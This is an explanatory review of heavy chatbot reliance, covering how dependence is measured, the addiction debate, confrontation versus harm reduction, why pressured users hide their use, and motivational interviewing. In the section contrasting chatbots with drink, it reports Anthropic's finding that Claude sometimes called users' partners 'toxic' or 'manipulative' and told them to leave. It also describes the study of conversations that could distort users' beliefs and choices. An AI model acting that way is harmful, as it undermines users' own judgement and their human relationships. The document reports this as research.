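# Confrontation and harm reduction when people rely heavily on chatbots

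## Heavy reliance on chatbots and two ways of responding to it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. More than a billion people now use AI, mostly for work, study and practical questions. Fewer people use chatbots for comfort, company or help with personal decisions, but some of them come to rely on a chatbot so heavily that a parent, partner or friend starts to worry.

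Someone worried about a person's heavy chatbot use can press them to admit a problem and stop, or accept that the use will continue for now and try to limit the harm. Companies that run chatbots face a similar choice when they decide how the software should answer someone who writes in distress for the fifth time that day. People who treat addiction have argued over this choice for decades, and nearly all the evidence comes from their field. Few trials have involved chatbot users, so the relevance of that evidence depends largely on how closely heavy chatbot use resembles drinking or gambling.

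### Reliance, over-reliance and dependence

The *assistant* is the AI model that talks with the user, and the *platform* is the company and the product around it. A *companion chatbot* is one built or mainly used for friendship, romance or role-play, such as Replika or Character.ai.

*Heavy reliance* means frequent use of a chatbot for support, company or decisions, whether or not it causes harm. A retired man who discusses the news with a chatbot every evening, except on Thursdays when he plays cards, relies on it heavily. *Over-reliance* is reliance that displaces sleep, work, relationships or the person's own judgement, as when a student stays up until three with a role-play character and misses morning classes. *Emotional dependence* is over-reliance in which the person needs the chatbot to manage feelings and is distressed without it. An example is a woman who has stopped confiding in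 her friends, cannot calm down after a quarrel until she has told the chatbot about it, and panics when the service goes down.

The retired man may well spend more hours with his chatbot than the woman does with hers, in which case a platform that tracked only session length, which is easy to measure, would flag him and miss her. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) makes the same point about later life. Similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role for the chatbot in managing emotion. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), after running automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The vast majority of conversations showed no signs of emotional engagement. Even among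 the heaviest users of voice mode, emotionally expressive talk made up a large share of use for only a small group.

### How Anthropic's study drew the line

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate dependence from mere use in more detail. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and their academic partners had AI models rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They mainly studied "disempowerment", meaning conversations that could lead people to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways they would not stand behind. They treated reliance as something that may make these outcomes more likely, and rated it on four levels. The examples below come from their rating guide, and the rates come from Anthropic's summary of the work.

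| Level | What marks it | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The person functions normally without the chatbot | Someone prepares talking points for a pay review | The great majority |
| Mild | Habitual checking, some unease without it | A medical student feels odd studying alone | About 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Difficulty coping and distress when it is unavailable | Someone returns three times in a day about a row with a boss | About 1 in 450 to 500 |
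| Severe | The person cannot function without it | Someone cannot choose lunch without asking | About 1 in 2,500 |

The guide also lists behaviors that do not count as dependency: long conversations, repeated sessions, sharing vulnerable material, asking about many areas of life, preferring the chatbot for certain tasks, and role-play. Calling the chatbot a friend, or working through painful feelings with it at length, does not count either, so long as the person keeps other support and can cope day to day. The deciding question is "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" If the person would function normally, the rating is "none", however heavy the use.

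That question identifies emotional dependence well, but it is less good at identifying over-reliance. The student who loses sleep to role-play might not mind an outage, and would then be rated "none" while failing a course. The reliance rating also largely leaves out handing one's decisions to the chatbot, because Sharma and colleagues measured that on separate scales. The guide is also less strict than its central question suggests. One of its "moderate" examples is a person with chronic anxiety who uses the chatbot several times a week, sees a therapist, and has a supportive partner. Without the chatbot, this person gets through an anxious spell by texting the partner or doing breathing exercises, which takes longer but works, and many relatives would call that coping.

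The rates count conversations, not people. Someone who depends on Claude probably talks to it often, which raises the count, but may mention the dependence in only one conversation out of fifty, which lowers it. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so nobody can convert their figures into a share of users. Their ratings are also rough, because although more than 95% fell within one level of a human rater's, the scale has only four levels, and a conversation rated "moderate" would meet that standard even if the human rated it "mild". OpenAI did count people, using different criteria, and estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of emotional reliance.

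In most of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had some human support, with gaps that the chatbot seemed to fill. In roughly a quarter, support had collapsed. Family and friends were absent or estranged, or the user had rejected their help. In a smaller share, the user had solid support and relied on the chatbot anyway. So most of these people probably still have someone who could talk to them about their reliance.

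### What the four-week trial found

The main experiment so far on how chatbot use affects people, which a study of transcripts cannot show, is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a way of talking (text, a neutral voice, or a warmer "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (anything at all, a set personal topic, or a set impersonal one). The trial had no group without a chatbot, and participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum.

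The randomised comparisons produced small differences, and neither an engaging voice nor personal topics raised emotional dependence on average in this sample. With daily time held constant, people in both voice groups ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, the estimated differences were 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who talked about whatever they liked. Among people who talked longer each day, the advantages of voice faded and impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence.

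Even these comparisons are imperfect. People talked longer with the engaging voice (about 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 by text), and controlling for a difference that the assignment itself caused weakens the protection against confounding that randomising provides.

Participants who talked longer each day ended lonelier, socialised less with real people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. These correlations do not show that longer use caused the worse outcomes. People having a bad month may feel lonelier and also talk more, and adjusting for their scores at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, does not rule that out. OpenAI and the MIT team state in their joint account that these links are not causal. Fang and colleagues also warn that high use alone cannot explain how people fare, and point to research on online games in which intensely involved players did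 better than lonely players who dropped in casually.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all nine groups over the four weeks. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both declines.

Because of its sample, the trial is informative about ordinary adults who take up a short daily chat, but much less so about someone who spends four hours a night with a companion chatbot, whose family is asking what to do. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. More than 70% had never used a companion chatbot. After the first week, the mean dependence score was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

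### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Families and newspapers tend to call that person addicted, and some researchers agree. A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity rather than a drug, with gambling as the standard example. Usually the activity takes over the person's thoughts, the person needs more and more of it, and stopping brings on something like withdrawal. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of the research, points out that there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. Some of the studies it covers still apply criteria from the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, to chatbot use.

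The case for calling heavy chatbot use an addiction rests mostly on users' own accounts. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish people hooked on escapist role-play, people hooked on a simulated companion, and people who fall into "epistemic rabbit holes", asking question after question. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, many users in that research tried to quit through willpower but could not resist going back. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue for an addiction framework on clinical grounds, because intensive use may unsettle people already vulnerable to psychosis. Their paper is a viewpoint article that draws on early clinical observations. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*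 (2026) describes the grief, anger and distress that users posted on Reddit after Replika removed its erotic role-play feature as resembling withdrawal, but acknowledges that no clinician could diagnose it as such.

The most direct challenge comes from a critical narrative review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, described in Dolan (2026), *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. The reviewers checked 12 original studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions. Attachment, in the psychologist's sense, requires that a person wants to stay close to the other, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Problematic use requires loss of control, the crowding out of other priorities, or persistence despite real harm. The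 studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The lack of proof for a separate disorder does not show that none exists. The review covers only twelve studies, some of them about physical robots, and the reviewers, who had lost their original search logs, do not claim the set is exhaustive. But the research on the other side is hardly stronger. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical studies of reliance, attachment and dependence on conversational AI, rating 16 as weaker evidence, six as moderate and none as strong. The fair reading at the moment is that some people do lose control of their chatbot use and suffer for it, but nobody has yet shown that this is a separate disorder.

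The two camps disagree about whether the distress in the Replika episode was more like losing a drug or losing a friend, since both make people feel terrible. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, leaves open whether trouble adapting to the loss of an AI companion is anything more than an understandable response to loss. *The adaptive ecological trap* (2026), a study of adolescents, contrasts the addiction model with a third reading, in which heavy use may be *compensatory*, a way of meeting needs that the rest of life leaves unmet.

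These readings point to different remedies. If the chatbot works like a drug, using it less is better, even though the first two weeks are hard, but if it fills a gap in someone's life, taking it away reopens that gap. The addiction label also attracts businesses that sell treatment. UKAT, a British rehab company, already invites people worried about their AI use to get in touch on a page called *What Is AI Addiction?*, although the page cites a 2025 paper titled *People are not becoming "AIholic"*.

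Findings from addiction care about abstinence, craving and relapse may not apply to heavy chatbot use at all, since they depend on it working like an addiction. Findings about how people react to being accused, lectured or listened to depend less on what the person is hooked on, because they concern how people treat each other. These are safer to apply to chatbot users, but they still need testing with this group.

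### Confrontation and harm reduction

*Confrontation* means pressing a person to admit a problem and stop, by argument, accusation, labels or threatened consequences. Its best-known early use in addiction care was at Synanon, a residential community for drug users that Charles Dederich founded in California in 1958. Members took turns attacking one another's excuses in group sessions called the Game, and treatment programmes elsewhere copied the method. Proponents believed that denial protects an addiction and that somebody has to break it. Vernon Johnson, an Episcopal priest, brought a gentler version to families in the 1970s. People then commonly believed that a drinker had to "hit bottom" before accepting help. Johnson thought relatives could bring about the crisis sooner by meeting the drinker together, with prepared statements and a treatment place ready. From the 1980s on, many counsellors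 turned away from the harsher forms.

*Harm reduction* means lowering the damage a behaviour does without requiring people to stop in order to get help. The practice is older than the term. In 1926 a British medical committee accepted that doctors could keep prescribing morphine or heroin to patients who could not manage without it. In New York in the mid-1960s, Vincent Dole and Marie Nyswander began giving heroin users a daily dose of methadone, a longer-acting opioid that let many of them live ordinary lives. Amsterdam's drug users' union started handing out clean needles in 1984, at first to prevent the spread of hepatitis. After AIDS arrived, governments that had been unwilling to support such schemes began to fund them.

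Confrontation and harm reduction can be seen as two ends of a range. At one end, a mother tells her son to delete the app tonight or lose his phone. At the other, she lets the nightly conversations go on and asks only that he keep seeing his doctor and call a crisis line, not the chatbot, if he ever thinks of killing himself. Limits that they both agree on fall in between. For example, they might agree that he won't have his phone in the bedroom after eleven, or that the chatbot may help him draft a message to an ex-girlfriend only after he has slept on it. Such a limit differs from a ban because he had a say in it and can reopen the question.

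The range from confrontation to harm reduction describes what one person asks of another, not the tone they use. A sister can very kindly ask someone to stop using a chatbot completely, and a father who tolerates the chatbot for years can still sneer at it every evening.

### How a chatbot differs from drink or gambling

Unlike slot machines, chatbots are also useful for work and study. In Anthropic's data, about 40% of conversations touched on software development and about 38% on education or career, and a person can use the same account for help with a spreadsheet and for company. People who stop drinking give up something they can live without, however hard that is, but people who give up chatbots altogether may lose a tool they are expected to have for their job or degree. Overeating is a closer comparison, because the person has to keep eating and the problem is how they eat.

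Unlike alcohol, a chatbot can reply to concerns about its use. A user who is told that the chatbot is ruining their marriage can ask it what to make of the charge. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, count this mutual influence among the features that human–chatbot exchanges share with close relationships. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the users to leave, and a wife who objects to the chatbot could easily be judged the same way. But chatbots also encourage human connection. When Fang and colleagues ran a classifier over the text conversations in their trial, about 23% of ChatGPT's messages for the average participant reminded the person of its value. People may not act on these reminders. In some of the most severe cases in Anthropic's data, users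 avoided other sources of support even though the chatbot had recommended them.

The last big difference is that the chatbot may be the person's main confidant. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard, describes a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant rated it below their human relationships. Among Claude conversations with strong emotional attachment, the most common role people gave the chatbot was substitute therapist. *Human 2.0?* (2026), a review of AI and well-being, observes that gamers and social media users are interacting with other people, while companion users are not. After a bitter argument about drinking, a drinker can talk to a friend, but a family that asks someone to give up a chatbot may be asking them to give up the confidant they would turn to. Heavy chatbot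 use is also harder to notice than drinking, which leaves a smell, or gambling, which drains a bank account. A conversation on a phone leaves few signs, so what the family knows depends largely on what the person tells them.

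## Why pressure makes people hide what they do

After a row with his wife about his companion chatbot, a man may talk to it less, or he may talk to it just as much but do so in the parked car before he comes into the house. Either way, his wife sees him using it less. *Concealment* means hiding a behaviour, or its extent, from people who might object. Reactance, shame and the fear of losing a source of comfort could each lead to it, and whom a person hides from would depend on which of these is the cause.

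### Reactance, shame and fear of loss

*Reactance* is the urge to restore a freedom that a person feels is being taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966, and *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* describes how researchers in social psychology, clinical psychology and communication have built on it since. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a paper about climate campaigns, describes it as a causal sequence. A person believes they are free to do something, and someone then threatens that freedom, for example with a ban or an attempt at persuasion. The threat arouses reactance, and the person tries to get the freedom back.

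Suppose a woman spends her evenings talking with a companion chatbot, and her husband tells her that it is pathetic and has to end. She gets angry and starts composing replies in her head. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports that a meta-analysis of 20 studies supports the view that reactance is this mixture of anger and hostile thoughts. She may argue with her husband, think less of him, or find the chats more attractive. She may also agree to stop and then carry on once he is asleep, which restores her freedom without another argument. Open defiance would also restore it, so reactance alone cannot explain why people hide what they do. Presumably they hide it when the consequences of defiance are too serious, as they are for a fourteen-year-old whose parents pay for the phone.

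Hiding that comes from reactance should begin after the pressure does and be directed at whoever applied it. The woman would hide how she spends her evenings from her husband, but she might happily mention the chatbot to her sister while complaining about him.

Shame can make people hide what they do before anyone has objected. *Gambling harms, stigmatisation and discrimination* (Penfold, Nicklin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *self-stigma*, believing the bad stereotype about people like oneself, from *anticipated stigma*, expecting others to judge. Self-stigma tends to lead to anticipated stigma. A man who talks to an AI girlfriend and thinks that only losers do so will assume that his friends would think the same of him. If his brother then calls him an addict, that will confirm his fear.

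Someone who hides their chatbot use out of shame hides it most from the people whose good opinion matters most to them, however kind those people are, and may find it easier to tell strangers. People who aren't ashamed of their use are unlikely to hide it. For example, a retired man who discusses the news with a chatbot every evening probably sees nothing embarrassing in it and will mention it to friends.

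The third reason people hide their use is that somebody might take the chatbot away. In May 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. Asked about losing it for personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Perhaps a quarter of these users, then, would find the loss serious and so have a reason to be careful around anyone who could take the chatbot away.

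People who rely heavily on a chatbot have reason to hide it from anyone who could restrict their use or press them to stop, such as parents who control the phone, a partner who might issue an ultimatum, and possibly a therapist who might advise stopping. A gentle manner doesn't help much, because the person fears what the listener can do. This fear probably grows with emotional dependence, so the people their families most need to hear from have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

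One way to tell these motives apart would be to look at what a person tells a fond sister who has never objected to the chatbot use and can't take the phone away. Someone acting from reactance or fear of loss could tell her if she kept it to herself, but someone who is ashamed would find it hard. Earlier studies cited in *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* found that teenagers are more likely to tell secrets to friends than to parents. This finding fits all three explanations, because friends can't confiscate anything and may also judge less.

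### A simple rule for telling

The considerations above fit into a rough rule. A person tells someone about the behaviour when

*chance of help × value of help > chance of punishment × cost of punishment + shame*

The rule is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities in chatbot users, and the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a sixteen-year-old talks with a role-play character until two in the morning and is starting to worry about it. He thinks there is a 50% chance that his mother would help if he told her, and he values that help at 10 points, so the expected benefit of telling her is 5 points. He thinks there is a 20% chance that she would take his phone, which he counts as a loss of 10 points, and he would lose another 2 in shame by telling her. The expected loss is 4 points, which is less than the benefit, so he tells her.

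Now suppose that, before he asks for help, she announces at dinner that she will take the phone from any child of hers she catches chatting with a bot at night. His estimate of the chance of punishment rises to 60%, the right side rises to 8, and he says nothing. She meant to reduce the late nights, but her threat has kept him from asking for help with them.

She could withdraw the threat. But if his shame were 5 or more, he would stay silent even if he were certain to keep the phone. This may be why a promise not to punish sometimes gets no response. A boy who sees nothing wrong with his late nights expects no useful help, so the left side is zero and any embarrassment is enough to keep him quiet.

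The rule covers fear of losing the chatbot, because that loss is a form of punishment. Reactance fits less well, because an angry person isn't weighing the consequences. The rule also leaves out the chance of being found out anyway, which makes it wiser to own up early. And it treats telling as all or nothing, when many people admit to part of what they do.

### How hiding misleads the observer

Relatives judge whether pressure has worked by the use they can see, but a threat can change both how much a person uses a chatbot and how much of that use they hide. In another invented example, a woman talks with a chatbot for four hours a day and hides a tenth of it. When her partner threatens to leave, she cuts down by half an hour and starts hiding half of what remains. Her partner sees her use fall by about half, although she still spends three and a half hours a day with the chatbot.

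| Daily use | Before the threat | After the threat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 4 hours | 3.5 hours | Down 12.5% |
| Share hidden | 10% | 50% | Five times as large |
| Hidden use | 0.4 hours | 1.75 hours | More than four times as much |
| Visible use | 3.6 hours | 1.75 hours | Down 51% |

Her partner sees her chatbot use fall by half and concludes that the threat worked, but her actual use has fallen by one eighth. Because she now hides half of it, the use her partner sees would have dropped from 3.6 hours a day to 2, a fall of 44%, even if she hadn't cut down at all. Her actual use would have to rise above 7.2 hours a day before her partner saw any increase over the original 3.6.

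This error is hard for a partner to correct. Someone who believes that a threat halved the problem will probably threaten again at the next sign of trouble, and each threat gives the woman more practice at hiding her use. The hidden hours are also likely to be the worse ones, since it is easiest to use a phone unseen when everyone else is asleep. Researchers who ask relatives how much someone uses a chatbot would make the same mistake, and so would overrate how well confrontation works.

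### What people who hide their gambling report

Gambling resembles heavy chatbot use in that a person can do it alone on a phone. Penfold and colleagues collected 389 posts in 27 threads from three British online forums where people discuss their own gambling problems. Many posters had told nobody outside the forum. One described hiding cups and gaming tickets that would show where they had been, and another wrote, "If I tell the truth, people will leave me." The researchers arranged the accounts into a tentative timeline in which concealment starts soon after the gambling does and lasts until a crisis. After a relapse, some people hide their gambling again.

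The few who had told their families described mixed reactions. One poster's mother was devastated but held her child and was, the poster wrote, "more reasonable than I will ever deserve." Another poster faced shouting and nasty comments, and their father would barely look up. That poster still wrote that they could breathe for the first time in ages, and planned to attend a first Gamblers Anonymous meeting the next day. Penfold and colleagues conclude that some people had feared a worse reaction than they got, while others had judged their families correctly.

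These accounts support the shame explanation best. Most of the posters were hiding from judgement before anyone knew enough to judge them. However, the way the posts were selected exaggerates this pattern, because the researchers searched the forums partly with words such as "shame", "stigma" and "embarrass", and anonymous forums attract people who have told no one else.

Punishment plays a larger part in *Qualitative exploration of gambling harm among UK veterans* (Dekel, Ekenna and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 14 former members of the British armed forces. One man said he told the army he was in debt and needed help, and then spent 13 months in a military corrective training centre without pay. Another asked for help and was told that the request would get him discharged. A third knew of one colleague who got counselling and another who was demoted, and concluded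 that "people just keep quiet." In terms of the disclosure rule, a few known cases of punishment were enough to make coming forward too risky for the rest.

But the veterans also hid their gambling from people who had no such power. One told his wife that the money had gone on bills and the car, and another borrowed from his brother "for rent or food". Several said that showing weakness had counted as failure in their training. Hiding could also make the gambling worse. One man kept betting in the hope of winning the money back before anyone found out. Chatbot users have no such losses to win back, but someone who stops confiding in a partner to protect a secret may rely on the chatbot more.

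Neither study can establish that pressure causes hiding. All of the veterans had gambling problems and were looking back over years, and nobody compared gamblers whose families had pressed them with similar gamblers whose families had not. People said they hid because they feared judgement and punishment, but they may be wrong about their own reasons.

### Teenagers and their parents

Studies of adolescents come closer to measuring the link between what parents do and what children hide. In *Active Parental Mediation and Adolescent Problematic Internet Use*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) surveyed 539 pupils, aged about 13 on average, at two schools in eastern China. They asked whether parents helped with and talked about what the pupils did online ("active mediation"). They also asked how often the pupils used ten common tricks to hide their online activity, such as minimising the browser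 when a parent walked in.

Pupils tended to hide less when their parents talked with them more. The correlation was −0.225, so differences in parental guidance account for about 5% of the differences in hiding. The association shrank by more than half when Liu and colleagues allowed for how well parents and children got on. Much of it may therefore arise because parents in warm families talk more and their children hide less anyway. Hiding correlated much more strongly with problematic internet use, at 0.545.

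Liu and colleagues explain their result by reactance, reasoning that children who have a say feel less need to fight for their freedom, but they did not measure reactance. They also used only the part of the questionnaire on guidance and left out the part on *restrictive mediation* (rules, limits and bans). Their survey therefore shows that hiding is less common where parents discuss things openly, but it does not directly test whether hiding is more common where parents impose restrictions. Because the pupils answered everything in one sitting, it is also possible that secretive children discourage their parents from talking to them.

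Researchers have to follow the same children over time to learn whether parental pressure or children's secrecy comes first. In *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries at ages 13, 15 and 16. They asked whether parents questioned their children, made rules about being kept informed, or used *psychological control*, which means getting one's way through guilt or by withdrawing affection. Adolescents who reported more psychological control later felt more overcontrolled, and those who felt overcontrolled told their parents less. Rules did not predict how much adolescents told their parents. Parents' questions predicted that adolescents would tell them more, but only when the researchers counted what adolescents volunteered and left out the items on keeping secrets.

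So manipulative pressure may cause the harm, rather than plain rules. A father can say "no phones upstairs after eleven" without adding the guilt of "after all we've done for you, you'd rather talk to that thing." However, the rules in this research were about telling parents where one was going and with whom, and a rule that takes away a source of comfort could work differently.

The strongest evidence against the idea that pressure causes hiding comes from research on teenage drinking. In *Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency*, adolescents who drank kept more secrets from their parents a year later than those who did not, and the more often they drank, the more they hid. Drinking was a better predictor of later secrecy than earlier secrecy was. Stricter parental control was associated with very slightly less secrecy. These teenagers seem to have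 kept secrets mainly because they had drinking to conceal.

Secrecy and misbehavior can also reinforce each other. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems*, which covers twelve cultural groups, reports that secrecy predicted later aggression and rule-breaking, which in turn predicted later secrecy. One likely reason is that parents who know less have fewer chances to step in.

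### What chatbot users keep from their partners

All the evidence so far on hiding itself comes from research on gambling, drinking and general internet use. The most detailed figures on chatbot users come from *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, May 2026), a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 15% of them, or roughly 365 people, said they often chatted with an AI companion that acts like a romantic partner.

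Among these frequent users, 30% said that their human partner knew nothing about their use, 11% that their partner was only somewhat aware, and 14% that their partner was mostly but not fully aware. In total, 55% had hidden at least part of their use. Users whose partner knew some but not all of it estimated that the partner knew about 37% on average, so if those estimates are roughly right, a partner who thinks they know everything may know only about a third.

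Another figure from the survey, 69%, is the share who said it was somewhat or extremely important to them that their partner not learn the *full extent* of their chatbot use, not the share who hide their use from their partner. According to the body of the report, Willoughby and colleagues counted only frequent users who were already hiding something. If those are the 55%, the figure corresponds to about 38% of all frequent users. The report's summary omits this condition and gives 69% of "users", which makes the wish for secrecy look more common than it was. The summary and the body also disagree on other numbers. The share who find it easier to talk about feelings with the AI than with real people is 68% in one and 88% in the other, which is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

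Among frequent users who had not told their partner everything, 52% thought the partner would disapprove, and 34% thought that telling would harm the relationship. Yet half of all regular users expected a positive reaction. The two groups differ, though Willoughby and colleagues see a contradiction between that optimism and the wish for secrecy. Regular users include many whose partner already knows and may not mind, while people who expect disapproval have good reason to hide their use. Some hiding seems to need little motive, since 42% of frequent users said that keeping the secret took little or no effort.

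People may also hide their chatbot use because of what the conversations contain. Willoughby told Deseret News (2026) that users often don't regard what they do as cheating, but wouldn't want a partner to read the transcript because it would read like cheating. A man in that position is hiding a romance, and would do so even if his partner had never criticized chatbots. We may learn little from his secrecy about a woman who uses ChatGPT to calm down after work.

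That second kind of use often goes unmentioned too. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19% had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 63% of those had told nobody. But they were not necessarily hiding it. More than half of these young people asked for such advice less than once a month, and a girl who once asked a chatbot about a bad day may never have thought to mention it. The researchers did not report whether anyone had objected. Young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were also more likely to have used a chatbot this way, so at least some of them already had an adult who could have asked about it.

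### What parents see and what teenagers describe

In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared how teenagers and parents write about AI companions on Reddit. They gathered 1,489 posts from forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents. After checking an AI model's work against human coders, they used the model to sort the posts by theme.

| Theme | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
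|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Use for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues think the differences depend on what a parent can notice. Parents can see hours of late-night use without reading the conversation, so they worry about dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. A sexual message stands out when a parent scrolls through the log. A chat about a fight with a friend is visible only in the log, and a parent who sees it there may well read past it.

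A parent can know roughly how many hours a child spends with a chatbot and still be wrong about what the child uses it for. Suppose a mother finds one explicit exchange in her daughter's log and deletes the app. She may think she has only removed pornography, when she has also removed what her daughter used on the nights she couldn't stop crying. Parents in these posts mostly described restricting access (39%) or monitoring it (37%), often after a discovery of this kind. About 32% described talking about rules or risks, and very few had used a chatbot together with their child.

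The comparison does not show that teenagers hide their use of chatbots for emotional support from their parents. Much of what parents miss may be in plain view but look unremarkable. The posts contain only scattered clear signs of concealment. For example, one parent wrote, "I know she's deleting the chats," and one teenager told ChatGPT everything while keeping it all from parents and friends. The two sets of posts also come from different families, and some of the parents were writing about small children. Parents also tend to post when something has gone wrong, which inflates the share of alarming discoveries.

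### Does the pressure come first?

If pressure makes chatbot users hide their use, the pressure has to come first. In *Secret Soulmates*, the 30% whose partner knew nothing about their use can hardly have been responding to that partner's complaints about it. Some may have heard the partner mock AI girlfriends in general, or may have promised to stop after an earlier quarrel and then carried on in secret. But many probably hid their use before there was any pressure, out of shame or because of what was in the chats. The gambling forums also suggest that secrecy often comes before pressure.

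Secrecy can also lead to pressure. A wife may start checking her husband's phone because she found an account he had hidden, and a survey taken afterwards would show pressure and secrecy together. A bad marriage could also cause both, as could heavier use, which gives relatives more to object to and the user more to hide.

Pressure may still make people hide what they do. Expected pressure counts too, and the veterans who kept quiet after seeing a colleague demoted had a real reason to expect it. Pressure may also do more to keep people hiding than to make them start. Threats and contempt probably give people who already have something to hide another reason to keep hiding it, but I wouldn't claim more than that. For chatbot users, even this claim relies on evidence about other groups.

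To settle whether confrontation makes people hide their chatbot use, a study would have to begin before the first confrontation and follow people through it. Researchers would need to record actual use on people's phones and laptops, with their consent, and keep the records from their families. Each week, they could ask relatives to estimate the person's use and treat the gap between the estimate and the record as a measure of hiding. A gap can also arise because a relative isn't paying attention, so researchers would have to ask users privately whether they hid anything, and why. The record could still miss some use, because someone determined to hide it can borrow another device.

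Timing alone would not show that pressure makes people hide what they do, since families apply pressure when things are getting worse. Randomly assigning pressure would solve this problem, but it would be unethical to tell parents to threaten their children. Researchers could instead offer a random half of a group of worried relatives coaching in how to ask without accusing, and offer it to the rest three months later. If the coached relatives pressed less, and the gap then closed faster in their families, pressure was probably helping to keep it open. The coaching might also make relatives warmer or more attentive, so the researchers would need to measure those changes too.

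A cheaper experiment could show chatbot users either an accusing or a curious message from an imagined partner and ask how much they would admit. That would measure only what people say they would do, but it could separate secrecy caused by pressure from secrecy caused by what the chats contain. It should include people with and without romantic chats. If those with romantic chats say they would admit equally little to both partners, the content of the chats would explain their secrecy better than the pressure does.

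## How a counsellor's manner affects resistance and change

Researchers have compared an accusing approach with a curious one among drinkers, but not yet among heavy chatbot users. In those comparisons, the person taking each approach was a trained counsellor rather than a partner. Counsellors suit this research because they can follow instructions to argue with one client and listen to the next, and they usually agree to be recorded. Nearly all of the research concerns drinking, drugs, gambling and gaming. The closest evidence on chatbots is an informal survey of what clinicians would say to a patient.

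### How motivational interviewing works

*Motivational interviewing* (MI) is a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. The American psychologist William Miller developed it partly by accident. Around 1980 he trained nine counsellors to give problem drinkers the same behaviour therapy, and three supervisors ranked the counsellors by how well they understood their clients. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, report that the ranking predicted clients' drinking six months later far better than the type of therapy did. Miller then spent a sabbatical in Norway, where young psychologists asked him to role-play sessions and kept stopping him to ask why he had said what he said, and the answers he wrote down became the method.

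Motivational interviewing (MI) assumes that most people with a worrying habit partly want to change it and partly want to carry on. *Change talk* is what a client says in favour of changing, and *sustain talk* is what they say in favour of carrying on. When a counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it, and saying those arguments aloud may make the client believe them more firmly. So an MI counsellor tries to let the client make the case for change.

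A session usually begins with an open question, one the client can't answer with yes or no. The counsellor then reflects the answer, restating its meaning in new words so that the client can agree or correct it. The counsellor also affirms efforts or strengths they have noticed, and periodically summarises what the client has said for and against change. Throughout, the counsellor listens for change talk and asks for more of it. NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing*, an entry in an American registry of tested programmes, adds that the counsellor asks permission before giving information or advice, and treats resistance as a signal to try something else. Planning comes last, once the client sounds ready to commit.

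Clients' answers depend heavily on which side of an issue the counsellor asks about. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* examines this in 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When the therapist asked about not taking medication, sustain talk followed 58% of the time and change talk 8%. When the therapist asked about both sides, change talk followed 36% of the time and sustain talk 19%. MI uses questions in this way to steer a conversation without arguing, but change talk may be worth less if a counsellor can get it by asking the right question.

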